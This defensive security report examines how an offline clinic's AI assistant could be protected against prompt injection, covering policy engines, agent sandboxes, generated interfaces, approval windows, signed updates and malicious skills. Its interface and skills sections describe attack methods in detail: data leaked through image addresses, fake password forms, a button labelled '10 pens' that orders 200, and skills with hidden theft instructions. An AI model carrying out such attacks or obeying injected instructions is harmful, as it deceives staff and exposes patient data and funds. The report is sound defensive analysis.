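Confirming everything would be tedious, so he suggests letting an agent spend up to $100 a day from a cryptocurrency wallet without asking. He would also limit the number and contents of the transactions, because an attacker could hide private data in them. If the clinic used the same limit for orders, a deceived assistant could waste $3,000 in a month without anyone's approval.

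The rules for messages don't cover other ways private data can leave. Buterin's agent can also search the web, so an injection could make it put private text in a search query. He suggests a stricter version in which only models without internet access can read private messages. The clinic's assistant meets that condition only while its internet connection is down.

The messaging service is a personal project with 11 recorded changes and no official release. Buterin warns readers not to copy his setup and assume it is secure.

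### IronCurtain

IronCurtain, which the security engineer Niels Provos released in February 2026, lets people write security rules in ordinary English. In one example on its website, an agent may read all the user's email and send email to their contacts. The agent must ask before emailing anyone else and may never permanently delete anything.

Provos, in *IronCurtain*, describes how the program turns such text into a policy:

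1. A model labels what each tool's fields do, such as naming a file to read or a file to delete.
2. It translates the English text into fixed rules and replaces phrases such as "my contacts" with actual lists.
3. It writes test cases, to which the program adds some written by hand, and runs them all against the rules.
4. If a test fails, a model repairs the rules, up to twice. If they still fail, the program rejects the policy.

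After that, ordinary code enforces the rules without a model. Every tool call passes through one trusted process, which checks it in two stages, according to Help Net Security's *IronCurtain*. The first applies built-in rules, which protect the policy files and logs and reject unknown tools. The second applies the user's rules to each field separately and uses the strictest result, so if the agent tries to copy a file from a permitted folder to a forbidden one, the process refuses the whole call. It also refuses any call that no rule covers.

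Suppose the clinic uses the email rules above and the assistant tries to email Hill Medical about a late delivery. The supplier is on the contacts list, so the process allows the call and passes it to the mail tool. The assistant then reads an injection with instructions to edit the policy files and add the attacker to the list. If it tries to do so, the process blocks the attempt at the first stage, and no rule the nurse writes could permit it. If the assistant instead tries to email the attacker, the process pauses and asks the nurse whether to allow it.

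If the assistant can edit the clinic's address book, an injection could make it add the attacker's address, which the next update of the contacts list might then permit. The example rules are looser than Buterin's because they let the assistant write to every contact without confirmation, so a deceived assistant could pass a self-copying injection to the other clinics.

IronCurtain can also run complete agents, such as Claude Code, in a container with no network connection. The container holds a fake key for the model provider. A program outside the container replaces it with the real key as each request leaves, so an attacker who steals the container's key gets nothing useful.

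To reduce interruptions, users can let a model approve actions that their own words clearly cover. If a programmer types "push my changes to origin", the model can approve uploading the changes, but "go ahead" isn't specific enough. The model receives only what the user typed and a cleaned-up description of the action, which makes it harder to attack. Even so, a security decision again depends on a model, and the feature is off by default.

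Provos calls IronCurtain a research prototype and lists several weaknesses. The translation can misread the user's intent, so he advises people to read the finished rules. The program also doesn't inspect the contents of permitted messages, so a deceived assistant could put patients' names in its email to Hill Medical without being blocked. His announcement includes no attack tests, so there is no measured success rate to compare with those of CaMeL or FIDES.

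### Agents as programs under an operating system

An operating system has to stay secure even when its users run malicious programs by mistake. Pirch and colleagues argue in their May 2026 paper that an agent's software should likewise treat the model as a user whom someone may have deceived. In this comparison, tools are like the services that an operating system offers to programs, and the harness is like the kernel, which decides what each program may do.

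The team tested four agents that people run on their own machines. OpenClaw has the most features, and IronClaw is a version designed for security. Nanobot has a small codebase, and NemoClaw, from Nvidia, runs OpenClaw inside a restricted container. The attacker knows each program's code and default settings but can reach the agent only through messages or through material it uses, such as files, websites and extensions.

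The team ran each agent in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that they restored to the same state before every test. A monitor in the operating system recorded whether the attack had changed a file or sent data, so the results didn't depend on what the agent reported. An attack counted as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts. All four agents used Qwen3.5 122B.

The table groups the 16 attacks by the protection they tested. Each entry gives how many attacks succeeded out of those that applied to that agent.

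| Protection | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control over tools | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Separation of users and extensions | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Sandbox | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Limits on communication | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Protected logs | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
| Total | 16 of 16 | 7 of 12 | 7 of 15 | 11 of 16 |

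Sandboxes did much better than the other protections. Nanobot's sandbox is off by default, but once turned on, it stopped all five attacks on it. IronClaw's and NemoClaw's each let one attack through because of a small mistake.

None of the four agents kept users' data separate or stopped the attacker from sending messages to outsiders. If the nurse and the doctor shared one of these assistants, anyone who could write to it might be able to read both of their conversations. Each agent's tools also share one context, so one tool's output can influence the next tool call. The team suggests giving each tool call its own context, containing only the data it needs, as some of the design patterns described earlier do.

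A better model wouldn't necessarily help. When the team repeated the attacks on IronClaw with Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5.5, most still worked, though some needed different wording.

The totals don't show which agents are safer. Some attacks didn't apply to IronClaw only because it lacks the feature they target, and a real attacker could combine several weaknesses. The study also tested only existing agents, so it doesn't measure how much an agent would slow down with better protection.

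### Asking before each new disclosure

*An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, 2026) presents GAAP, an execution environment designed for an attacker who controls everything the model outputs and may control any outside service the agent contacts. GAAP guarantees that this attacker learns only the private data the user has agreed to share with them.

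In GAAP, the user stores private data under names such as "date of birth". The model writes a plan that uses these names, and GAAP fills in the values and tracks where they go. Before a tool call would reveal an item to someone new, GAAP asks the user and saves the answer. FIDES relies on someone to mark which data is trusted, but GAAP treats all data as untrusted, including the user's own prompt.

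GAAP also keeps a log of what it has shared. Suppose the nurse lets the assistant give a patient's name to Hill Medical for a special order. A week later, the assistant downloads the receipt and is about to send it to another clinic. Because the log shows that Hill Medical received the name, GAAP treats the receipt as something that might contain it, and checks whether the other clinic is allowed to receive the name.

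The team tried seven attacks on each of 20 tasks, and GAAP blocked all of them. All seven worked against an ordinary agent on at least some tasks. Five worked against an agent that used a second model as a judge, and five against Conseca, in which an isolated model writes rules for each task. An independent test would be useful because the team put together both the tasks and the attacks, but GAAP's result depends on ordinary code, not on a model noticing an attack.

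GAAP completed about as many AgentDojo tasks as the ordinary agent and 10% fewer on AgentDyn, where unexpected steps are common. In one task, the site asked for a code and another attempt at a purchase, but GAAP's plan had already ruled out a second attempt. Security took much more time and money:

| | Ordinary agent | GAAP |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per task | 28 seconds | 188 seconds |
| Cost of running both benchmarks | $28.25 | $80.78 |

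The extra time comes mainly from writing plans for situations that never arise. GAAP generated about 11,000 tokens per task, compared with about 1,100 for the ordinary agent. These tests used OpenAI's hosted GPT-5.6 Sol. If Qwen3.8 27B generated as many tokens on the clinic's laptop, at 20 a second, a task would take about nine minutes with GAAP and one minute with the ordinary agent.

GAAP also interrupted the user 1.5 times per task on average, down from 3.8 when it didn't remember earlier answers. The test used 100 tasks, 80 of them variations on the other 20, so remembering answers probably helped more than it would with varied work. Many of the questions were about sharing data with the model's provider. A clinic that ran the model on its own laptop could permanently allow sharing data with the model, which would leave about 0.8 questions per task.

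GAAP protects only the secrecy of data, so the clinic would still need a policy that limits order quantities.

### Which controls work offline

All of these controls can run on the laptop or in the equipment, but some need occasional help from outside.

| Control | Enforced offline? | What needs a connection |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow tools | Yes | Nothing |
| Policy engine | Yes | Translating new rules, if a hosted model does it |
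| Separate passwords | Yes | Renewing passwords or keys that expire |
| Sandbox | Yes | Getting fixes for newly discovered flaws |
| Permitted addresses | Yes | Finding out that an address has a new owner |
| Confirmation by a person | Yes, at the laptop | Approving actions remotely from a phone |
| Limits in equipment | Yes | Nothing |

Of the two systems above, Buterin's is closer to what the clinic needs because he built it around a local model. IronCurtain enforces its rules without a model, but its setup instructions require an API key for Anthropic, Google or OpenAI. The clinic would have to adapt IronCurtain to run a local agent. It should also translate and read the rules before the internet connection fails.

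The policy engine should check each queued message twice. It should examine the message when the assistant writes it on Monday, while staff can still find the letter that prompted it. It should check the recipient again on Thursday, after the laptop reconnects and updates its list of permitted addresses but before the mail program sends anything.

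## Interfaces generated on the fly, and how they can deceive

Many of these controls end with the nurse deciding whether to go ahead, based largely on what she sees on the screen. Some agents use a generated interface, which is a screen, form or small application that the model creates for the task at hand. If an injection has deceived the model, the attacker can influence the interface's design.

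Generated interfaces are popular because they save typing. A2UI, a project that defines a format for them, gives the example of booking a restaurant table with one short form instead of several messages about the day and time. Google's *A2UI v0.9* (2026) describes a health app that displays lab results, vaccine expiry dates or clinic locations when they become relevant, so people don't have to look for them in menus.

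### Writing a program or describing a form

A model can create an interface by writing a complete web page or program, which the host (the software that displays it) runs in a sandbox. The model can make almost any interface this way, such as a chart of fridge temperatures that a nurse can zoom in on. But the host runs code that nobody has checked, so safety depends on the sandbox.

Alternatively, the model can send a description of the interface, such as a number field labelled "Insulin pens" followed by a button. The host draws each element with its own code, and only if the element is in a fixed list called the component catalogue. The model therefore can't add a program, but it also can't create a zoomable chart unless the catalogue has one.

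### From the agent to the nurse's click

A2UI, short for Agent to UI, uses a component catalogue. According to A2UI's project page, version 0.9.1 is the current production release and version 1.0 is a release candidate. The example below follows the version 1.0 specification, A2UI (2025). Suppose the nurse asks the assistant for a form to order insulin. The agent could send this:

```
{
  "version": "v1.0",
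  "createSurface": {
    "surfaceId": "insulin_order",
    "catalogId": "clinic_catalog",
    "components": [
      {"id": "root", "component": "Column",
       "children": ["pens", "send"]},
      {"id": "pens", "component": "TextField",
       "label": "Insulin pens",
       "value": {"@path": "/order/pens"}},
      {"id": "send_text", "component": "Text",
       "text": "Send order"},
      {"id": "send", "component": "Button",
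       "child": "send_text",
       "action": {"event": {
         "name": "order_insulin",
         "context": {"quantity": {"@path": "/order/pens"}}}}}
    ],
    "dataModel": {"order": {"pens": "10"}}
  }
}
```

The exchange then goes as follows:

1. The renderer, the part of the host that draws interfaces, creates a surface, which is an area for the form to appear in.
2. It looks up each component in the clinic's catalogue. It starts with the one called "root" and uses the names to work out where the others go. If the agent asks for a component that isn't in the catalogue, the renderer returns an error, which the model can use to correct the form.
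3. The text field shows the value stored at /order/pens, which is 10. The nurse changes it to 12. The renderer updates its stored value but doesn't tell the agent yet.
4. She presses the button. The renderer sends the agent a message with the name of the action, the surface, the button, the time and the quantity, which is now 12.
5. The agent usually turns this message into a hidden user query for the model, such as "The user ordered 12 insulin pens". The model then generates the tool call that places the order.
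6. The agent can update the form to show that it has sent the order, or delete the surface.

After the nurse clicks, the model still has to generate the tool call that places the order, so an injection could change the quantity even if the form was correct and the nurse filled it in properly.

A form can also include checks, such as a rule that disables the button unless the quantity is between 1 and 30. These checks catch typing mistakes but don't stop an attacker, because the model chooses which checks to include and a deceived model can leave them out.

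### Pages supplied with a tool

MCP Apps is an extension of the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. A tool's developer writes the interface page in advance, and the model only calls the tool. The extension was announced in January 2026, with support in Claude, ChatGPT and other programs (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

When the agent calls a tool that has a page, the host fetches the page from the tool's provider. The host displays the page in an isolated frame with restricted permissions and passes it the tool's results. Hill Medical, for example, could supply an order form that its programmers had written and tested.

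The page can send the host requests to call other tools, open links, send messages in the conversation or add text to the model's context. A page from a dishonest supplier could therefore deliver an injection itself. Besides isolating the frame, hosts can review the page's code before displaying it, log its messages, and require the user's approval for any tool call it requests. But the announcement says only that hosts "can require" this approval, so the clinic would need to check whether its host does.

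A page must also declare every network address it uses, according to Model Context Protocol's *CSP & CORS*. The browser then blocks requests to any other address.

| | Page written by the model | A2UI | MCP Apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who designs the screen? | The model, during the task | The model, using fixed components | The tool's developer, in advance |
| What does the host receive? | Program code | A description | Program code |
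| What limits the damage? | The sandbox | The catalogue | The isolated frame |

### Google's comparison with pages made by experts

Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues (2026), in *Generative UI*, tested a system at Google in which a Gemini model writes a whole web page for each request. The model gets detailed instructions and tools for searching the web and finding or generating images. Ordinary programs then correct common mistakes in the finished page.

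The team compared these pages with plain text, text with headings and other simple formatting, the top Google search result, and a page that a human expert made for the same request. The experts were freelance web developers, who received $100 to $130 per page and spent about three to five hours on each.

The team sampled 100 requests from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots, and removed 8. It wrote a second set of 100, mostly requests for information. Two people judged each pair of results and could prefer either result or neither. The table shows the percentage of judgements that favoured each side.

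| Generated page compared with | LMArena: generated page preferred | LMArena: alternative preferred | Information requests: generated page preferred | Information requests: alternative preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 97.0 | 3.0 | 95.5 | 3.5 |
| Formatted text | 82.8 | 13.9 | 90.5 | 6.5 |
| Top search result | 90.0 | 6.7 | 73.5 | 19.0 |
| Expert's page | 35.3 | 50.0 | 30.0 | 55.5 |

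According to the paper's abstract, the generated pages were at least comparable to the experts' in 50% of cases. The 50% is the sum of the 35.3% of judgements that favoured the generated page and the 14.7% with no preference. The same calculation gives 44.5% for the information requests.

The judges saw finished pages, so the results don't reflect how long each page took to generate. Leviathan and colleagues say this can often take a minute or two, and that displaying the page as the model writes it cuts the wait by about half. A nurse with a patient in front of her might prefer plain text that appears immediately.

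The study also didn't include forms drawn from a catalogue, so it doesn't show that writing a whole page produces a better order form than A2UI would. It didn't measure whether people completed tasks correctly either, so an attractive page with the wrong dose could still win a comparison like this.

Weaker models made many more output errors on the LMArena requests. Pages from Gemini 3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash had none, but 29% of pages from Gemini 2.0 Flash and 60% from Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite had errors. On the information requests, at most 1% of pages from either of the two weaker models had errors, so difficulty seems to depend heavily on the request.

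### What a laptop can generate in time

The time to create an interface depends mainly on how many tokens the model writes. The A2UI specification includes a complete contact form with fields for a name, email address and phone number, a choice of contact method, and a newsletter checkbox. The messages that create it contain about 3,700 characters, or roughly 1,200 tokens at three characters per token.

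Genkit's *Generative UI (A2UI)*, the documentation for a Google toolkit, describes a shorter notation that the toolkit translates into A2UI messages. According to the documentation, the notation uses far fewer tokens, but it doesn't give a number, so the table uses an assumed figure of a third as many. Leviathan and colleagues don't give the length of their pages, so the table uses an assumed 8,000 tokens for a page with some interactive parts.

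The speeds are typical of Qwen3.8 27B on a laptop and of the faster Qwen3.5 35B on the Nvidia laptop described earlier.

| What the model writes | Tokens | Time at 20 tokens/s | Time at 90 tokens/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole web page | 8,000 | 6 min 40 s | 1 min 29 s |
| A2UI form | 1,200 | 1 min | 13 s |
| The same form in shorter notation | 400 | 20 s | 4 s |
| Only the values for a stored form | 75 | 4 s | 1 s |

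These times don't include the model's reasoning. At 20 tokens a second, reasoning for as long as Qwen3.8 27B did before drawing the pelican would add more than 18 minutes to each row. The clinic should turn reasoning off for simple forms.

Mistakes add more time, because a model that makes an error in a web page may have to rewrite much of the page. With a catalogue, ordinary code can find many errors before the nurse sees the form. According to Genkit, the most common error is putting a label where the name of a component belongs. Its Dart version asks the model once to fix a description that doesn't compile.

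An experimental system called Zero-App OS shows how hard it can be for a small model to write whole programs. According to WirelessWire's *アプリがすべて生成されるOS。AIはついにOSそのものを変えてしまった* (2026), the system has no installed applications. When the user types "tetris", a model with about 2.5 billion parameters, running on an ordinary processor without a graphics card, writes the game. If the program crashes, the system sends the model details of what went wrong and has it try again.

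The developer reports that the system succeeded on 24.7% of 73 test requests, with up to six attempts at each. When WirelessWire's reporter asked for a program to draw a fractal, the system gave up after six corrections. It did much better at repairing small faults, fixing 18 of 20 on the first attempt. The model has to write in assembly language, which is close to the processor's own instructions, so these results probably understate what a small model could do with web pages. Larger laptop models can write simple programs, such as Buterin's flashcard app.

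For its monthly jobs, the clinic should store finished forms and let the model fill in the values. It could use a catalogue for less common requests, and generate whole pages only for things like charts, when the nurse can wait.

### Keeping fonts, images and code on the laptop

A generated page can fail offline even if the model runs locally. An early version of the instructions for Google's system has the model load a styling library, Tailwind, from the internet, search the web for facts, and get images from a server. Without a connection, the page would lose its pictures, any current information, and most of its layout.

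A2UI relies less on outside resources, but its components can still depend on online files. Genkit's web example downloads a font that turns words into icons. If the font is missing, the nurse may see the word "warning" instead of a symbol, which is untidy but readable. A missing photograph of a medicine's packaging could be more serious if she relies on it to choose between two strengths.

The clinic should save the fonts, icons, images and code libraries it needs, and tell the model to use only those. Developers of MCP Apps pages often put everything into a single file. nanoHUB, a platform for scientific software, says such files can reach several megabytes and gives an example of about 6 MB. That is far smaller than the model's weights, and the model doesn't have to generate any of it.

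Storing everything locally also improves security. If no page needs the internet, the host can block all of a page's network requests, even when the laptop is online.

### How an injected agent can misuse a screen

A generated screen can carry data out of the clinic in an image's address, as in the ForcedLeak attack. EchoLeak, which the research team Aim Labs disclosed in June 2025, used the same method against Microsoft 365 Copilot. The hidden instructions arrived in an email, and the browser sent the data without the user clicking anything. Microsoft had restricted where images could come from, but the researchers bypassed this by sending the request through a permitted Microsoft service. Microsoft has since fixed the flaw.

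A catalogue doesn't prevent this if it allows images from any address. Genkit warns that its validation checks a form's structure but not values such as image addresses, and advises developers to restrict which addresses the browser can contact. The clinic could also replace the image component with one that accepts only the names of files on the laptop.

The request fails while the connection is down, but the browser may try again if the nurse reopens the page once the connection is back. A link leaks data only if somebody clicks it, but an injected agent can tempt someone to click by labeling it "View recall notice".

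An injected agent can also ask for secrets. A2UI's basic catalogue includes a text field that hides what the user types, as password fields do. The agent could put this field in a form, tell the nurse that the session with Hill Medical has expired, and ask for her password. Even if the clinic keeps that password in a separate process so the agent can't read it, the form sends the agent whatever she types.

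A2UI has an option that includes all the data on a surface in every message to the agent that created the surface. With this option on, the nurse could send the password even by pressing "Cancel" instead of "Log in".

Removing the text field that hides what is typed would make fake password forms less convincing, but the assistant could still label an ordinary text field "Password". A better rule is that staff never type a password anywhere the assistant can draw, and that the real login screen always appears elsewhere.

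### A label for 10 pens and an order for 200

A generated form can show the nurse one thing and send another. Suppose an injection makes the model create this button:

```
{"id": "send_text", "component": "Text",
 "text": "Order 10 insulin pens"},
{"id": "send", "component": "Button",
 "child": "send_text",
 "action": {"event": {
   "name": "order_insulin",
   "userMessage": "Ordered 10 insulin pens",
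   "context": {"quantity": "200"}}}}
```

This is valid A2UI. The nurse reads "Order 10 insulin pens" and presses the button, and the renderer sends the agent a request for 200. The model also writes the "userMessage" field, a readable description of what she did, so if the clinic's log keeps only this description, it will also show 10.

A2UI lets the agent give a button a separate spoken label, which the specification requires screen readers to read aloud instead of the visible text. This is useful when the visible text is unclear, but a deceived model could make a button that a sighted nurse sees as "Send order" and a blind nurse hears as "Cancel order".

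The agent can also change a form after the nurse has read it, because A2UI lets agents update a surface's data at any time. If the form doesn't show the quantity, the agent could change it from 10 to 200 just before she clicks, without her seeing it. A page written by the model could do the same with a few lines of code.

An interface can deceive through text alone. For example, a text component could display a message that no recalls affect the clinic's stock when one does. The A2UI project describes its interfaces as "safe like data, but expressive like code". A catalogue protects the laptop from foreign code, but it can't prevent a component from displaying false text.

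| Misuse | Page written by the model | Form from a catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| Run the attacker's code | Possible inside the sandbox | Blocked |
| Send data in an image's address | Possible unless the host blocks the address | Possible if the catalogue allows outside images |
| Ask for a password | Possible | Possible |
| Show a different order from the one sent | Possible | Possible |
| Give a false summary | Possible | Possible |

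### Approvals drawn from the actual tool call

The clinic can protect orders by having trusted code, which the model can't change, display the final approval screen. A2UI's project page lists approval dashboards among the things agents could generate. Such a dashboard might help the nurse gather information, but pressing a button on it shouldn't authorise an order.

Suppose the nurse has pressed the misleading button and the model asks to order 200 pens. If the policy engine refers the order to her, the approval should work like this:

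1. The harness pauses the tool call and stores an exact copy of it.
2. Trusted code puts the values from that copy into a fixed template. The assistant's builder wrote the labels, so the model can't change "Quantity" to something else.
3. The code adds facts from records that the assistant can't edit, such as the clinic's usual order.
4. The host displays the result in a part of the screen reserved for approvals, where no generated page or form can draw.
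5. If the nurse approves, the harness carries out the stored call once. If the model changes any value, the harness asks again.

The nurse would see something like this:

| Approval needed | |
|---|---|
| Action | Place an order |
| Supplier | Hill Medical |
| Medicine | Insulin pens |
| Quantity | **200** |
| Usual order | 10 |
| Largest order in the past year | 15 |
| Deliver to | This clinic |

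The display shows what the ordering system will receive, regardless of what the earlier form showed or how the model interpreted her click.

The reserved area must stay visible, so the host shouldn't let a generated page fill the whole screen. Otherwise, a page could imitate both the clinic's software and its approval window. Clicking the imitation still wouldn't authorise anything if the real approval goes through a separate connection, like port 7000 in Buterin's messaging service. But the nurse might believe she had refused an order when she had only clicked a picture of the "Refuse" button.

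An attacker could also put misleading text inside the tool call, for example by filling an order's comment field with "The doctor has already approved this". The display should mark such text as part of the order, show it without formatting and place it below the quantity and address. If the comment is too long to fit, the nurse should have to open it before she can approve the order.

In 2025, the security company Checkmarx demonstrated Lies-in-the-Loop, an attack that exploits badly designed approval requests. Hidden instructions in a problem report led Claude Code to ask permission for a dangerous command. The request contained so much harmless-looking text that the dangerous part could scroll out of view. The programmer could still refuse, but the request was misleading. A fixed template would make this attack harder when an agent asks for approval of an order, which has only a few fields.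 It would help less with a long command, because the user still has to understand the command.

An attacker can also try to explain away accurate information in the approval window. The attacker could use the generated form to tell the nurse that the next window will show 200 because Hill Medical now counts single doses instead of pens. If she believes this, she will approve the wrong order even though the window shows the correct number. To make this less likely, the approval window could show the units and expected price from the clinic's own catalogue, along with advice to phone the supplier about any unexplained change.

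### Approving out of habit

A clear approval window helps only if the nurse reads it. Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But when the right answer is nearly always yes, people have little reason to keep checking.

Suppose the clinic's assistant does 20 tasks a day and asks 1.5 questions per task, the average in the GAAP tests. Over 20 working days, the nurse answers 600 questions. At 10 seconds each, that takes 100 minutes a month. If one question is harmful, she has to notice it among 599 harmless ones.

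None of the designs described earlier shows that people can do this reliably. Kolluri and colleagues assumed it, so their results apply to a perfectly attentive user.

Sending the nurse fewer requests should help most. If the policy engine allows ordinary orders within fixed limits, the nurse might see five requests a month instead of 600 and could spend several minutes on each. The limits should be low enough that the clinic can afford any wrong orders they let through.

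The remaining requests should look different from one another. A window that always has the same question and a large "Approve" button encourages people to click without reading. For an unusual order, the clinic could have the nurse type the quantity instead of showing it on the approval button. Typing "200" gives her another chance to notice that she expected 10. But if every order required this, she would probably start copying the number without thinking.

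### Requiring a person and a model to agree

Buterin's proposal that a person and a model must both approve risky actions works only if they make different mistakes. For example, a tired nurse may overlook an extra zero that a model would catch, while a model may believe a story that the nurse knows is false.

The chance that a harmful request gets through is:

P(both approve) = P(nurse approves) × P(model approves, given that the nurse does)

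If the nurse approves 20% of harmful requests and the model independently approves 10%, only 2% get past both. But the two may make the same mistakes. An order for 12 pens instead of 10 looks reasonable to both, and so might a new delivery address on a convincing letterhead.

If the clinic uses a public open-weight model as its reviewer, an attacker can also test requests on a copy until the copy approves one. The table uses invented rates to show how much this could matter.

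| Situation | Nurse approves | Model approves | Harmful requests that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse alone | 20% | – | 20% |
| Both, with independent mistakes | 20% | 10% | 2% |
| Both, after the attacker has practised on the model | 20% | 100% | 20% |
| The same, but the nurse has come to rely on the model | 60% | 100% | 60% |

In the last case, adding the model has made the clinic less safe, because the nurse now assumes the model would have caught anything serious. To reduce this risk, the window shouldn't show the model's verdict until she has made her own decision. The host can then show her any disagreement and prompt her to look again.

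The advice of Xiang and colleagues implies that the reviewing model should receive the tool call and the clinic's records, but not the supplier's letter or the generated form. It might then miss the reason for a genuine change. The review could take only a few seconds on the laptop, because the prompt is short and the answer can be a single word.

The model will also reject some genuine requests. If it wrongly rejects 2% of 600 requests a month, the nurse has to deal with 12 mistakes. She needs a way to overrule it, especially when a patient is waiting for medicine. But if she can do so with one click, its rejections are only advisory. For an expensive order, the clinic could require a second member of staff to overrule the model.

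Buterin hasn't published a test of joint approval, and his own model changed its answer about the scam email, which is some reason for caution. Joint approval makes most sense for the few requests that the policy engine already flags as unusual, where the extra delay is acceptable. The policy engine's limit on quantities should still apply, so that an order for 2,000 pens fails even if the nurse and the model both approve it.

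## Updates, added skills and revocation while disconnected

The clinic's protections become outdated as researchers find flaws in sandboxes, suppliers change their addresses, and developers release models that resist injection better. Even an air-gapped clinic therefore has to bring in new files, and each delivery gives an attacker another chance to attack.

Documents such as price lists and recall notices arrive most often. The clinic also needs software fixes and, occasionally, a new model. A 17 GB model file would take nearly two hours to download at 20 Mbit/s, so a courier with a memory stick may be quicker. Staff may also want to add skills, which *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026* defines as text files, often bundled with programs, that teach an agent how to use those programs for a certain task.

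A hostile software update can replace the policy engine and the sandbox, which a hostile price list would have to get past before it could do harm.

### One update, from publisher to laptop

Suppose a publisher releases a new version of the clinic's model. It could reach the laptop like this:

1. The publisher calculates a cryptographic hash of the file. It then uses its private key to sign a short record containing the hash, the file's name and the version number.
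2. A technician in town downloads the file and the record and copies both to a memory stick.
3. At the clinic, a small program reads the stick without running anything on it. It calculates the hash again and checks the signature with the publisher's public key, which the laptop already holds. If anyone has changed a single bit of the file, the hashes won't match.
4. The program refuses any version older than the installed one. Otherwise, an attacker could deliver a genuine old version with a known flaw, and its signature would still be valid.
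5. Staff test the new model in a sandbox with invented patients.
6. If it passes, the laptop switches to the new model and keeps the old one on disk.

As with messages between the clinics, the signature proves that someone with the publisher's key signed this exact file, but not that the file is harmless. The publisher may be dishonest, an attacker may have stolen the key, or the publisher may have signed a file without knowing what was in it.

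Hardware can extend the check to the laptop's startup. Meyer and Larmanjat suggest anchoring an agent's identity in a Trusted Platform Module, a chip that stores keys, and using the chip to validate the operating system and the agent's software before the laptop boots. This makes it hard to secretly replace the policy engine or copy the agent's identity to another laptop. But the chip would accept a harmful update with a valid signature, and it can't detect whether an injection has manipulated the model.

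Testing can reveal some problems that a signature doesn't. The technician could repeat twenty of last month's tasks with both models and compare the tool calls, then add a few documents with planted injections. This would also catch unintended faults, such as a new model that formats its orders differently. Similarly, the Frontier Model Forum says developers can use a sandbox to test tools from outside a vetted directory before giving them access to real data.

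The technician can use government guidance for general computer systems for the ordinary parts of this process. In its June 2026 brief, the Forum says several frameworks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, including one on secure software development, are still relevant to the infrastructure around agents. It also warns that existing security frameworks weren't designed for some of the problems agents create.

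If the new model causes problems after a week, staff need to be able to restore the previous one. Buterin uses NixOS, a version of Linux that describes a computer's whole setup in one file, which makes it easy to restore an earlier setup. The clinic should let staff restore only the copy already on its disk, so that the rule against old versions still applies to memory sticks.

Restoring the software doesn't undo what the agent did with it. The agent may already have sent orders, and its memory may still contain false notes. Staff also have to restore the agent's notes and settings, and change any password the agent could read.

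### What a malicious skill can do

An agent will often treat a skill as instructions from its owner, even though the skill may look like a page of advice. *How to use OpenClaw safely* (Corrons, 2026) gives the example of a music skill that makes playlists as promised, while hidden instructions tell the agent to search the user's files for tax documents and email the contents to a stranger. MITRE (2026), a non-profit research organisation, notes in its investigation of OpenClaw that such a skill doesn't have to break into the system, because it can compromise the system by giving it instructions.

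Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, adds that an installed skill can act under the agent's identity and use the accounts the agent is logged in to. To a supplier, an order caused by a malicious skill would look like any other order from the clinic.

Training the model against injection doesn't always help. Some Claude Code skills contain commands whose output the harness inserts into the skill's text. Datadog Security Labs' *Malicious Coding Agent Skills and the Risk of Dynamic Context* (2026) points out that these commands run before the model sees the skill, so the model can't refuse them. A sandbox around the harness could still limit the damage.

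Removing a skill may not end the attack either. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection (Part II)* (2026) describes skills that change what an agent does the next time it starts.

### Where the 15% figure comes from

People often repeat that roughly 15% of skills are malicious, and Buterin quotes the figure in his April post. Its earliest source appears to be a press release of 4 February 2026 from Gen (2026), the company behind Norton and Avast, which reported malicious instructions in "nearly 15% of the skills seen". Gen doesn't say in the release how many skills it saw or how it judged them. It used the same release to launch a scanner for skills, so it had a commercial reason to publicise a high number.

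A day later, Corrons, who works for Gen, wrote that nearly 15% of OpenClaw skills contained malicious instructions. This figure seems to cover all OpenClaw skills, not just those Gen had seen, and it too comes without a sample size or method.

Other companies published counts at about the same time. Bitdefender's *Helpful Skills or Hidden Payloads?* reports malicious behaviour in around 17% of the OpenClaw skills it analysed in the first week of February. Semgrep's *OpenClaw Security Engineer's Cheat Sheet* gives two counts for ClawHub, OpenClaw's main marketplace, one by Koi Security and one by the researcher Paul McCarty. The security company Snyk examined skills from ClawHub and a second marketplace, Skills.sh. The largest of these studies, *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026), collected 238,180 skills and compared the results of several scanners.

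| Who counted | Skills examined | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gen | Not stated | Malicious instructions | Nearly 15% |
| Bitdefender | OpenClaw skills, early February | Malicious behaviour | About 17% |
| Koi Security | 2,857 on ClawHub | Malicious skills | 341 (11.9%) |
| Paul McCarty | 2,857 on ClawHub | Malicious skills | 386 (13.5%) |
| Snyk | 3,984 on two marketplaces | At least one critical security problem | 534 (13.4%) |
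| Snyk | The same 3,984 | Malicious skills confirmed by hand | 76 (1.9%) |
| Holzbauer and colleagues | 62,163 on Skills.sh | Alerts from Gen's scanner | 8,552 (13.8%) |
| Holzbauer and colleagues | 27,111 on Skills.sh | Alerts from all five scanners compared | 33 (0.12%) |

So 15% is in line with other counts from ClawHub in early February 2026, but it is a poor estimate for skills in general. *Hundreds of Malicious Skills Found in OpenClaw's ClawHub* (Underhill, 2026) reports that 335 of the 341 malicious skills Koi found seemed to come from a single campaign. Without that campaign, Koi would have found 6 among about 2,500, or 0.2%. The high percentages may reflect one attacker's activity more than the behavior of typical skill authors.

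The counts also mix malicious skills with insecure ones. VirusTotal (2026) found malicious characteristics in hundreds of the more than 3,000 skills it had analysed, but notes that many skills its system flagged as dangerous were merely insecure. Snyk's 76 confirmed cases are a minimum, since its researchers didn't check every skill by hand.

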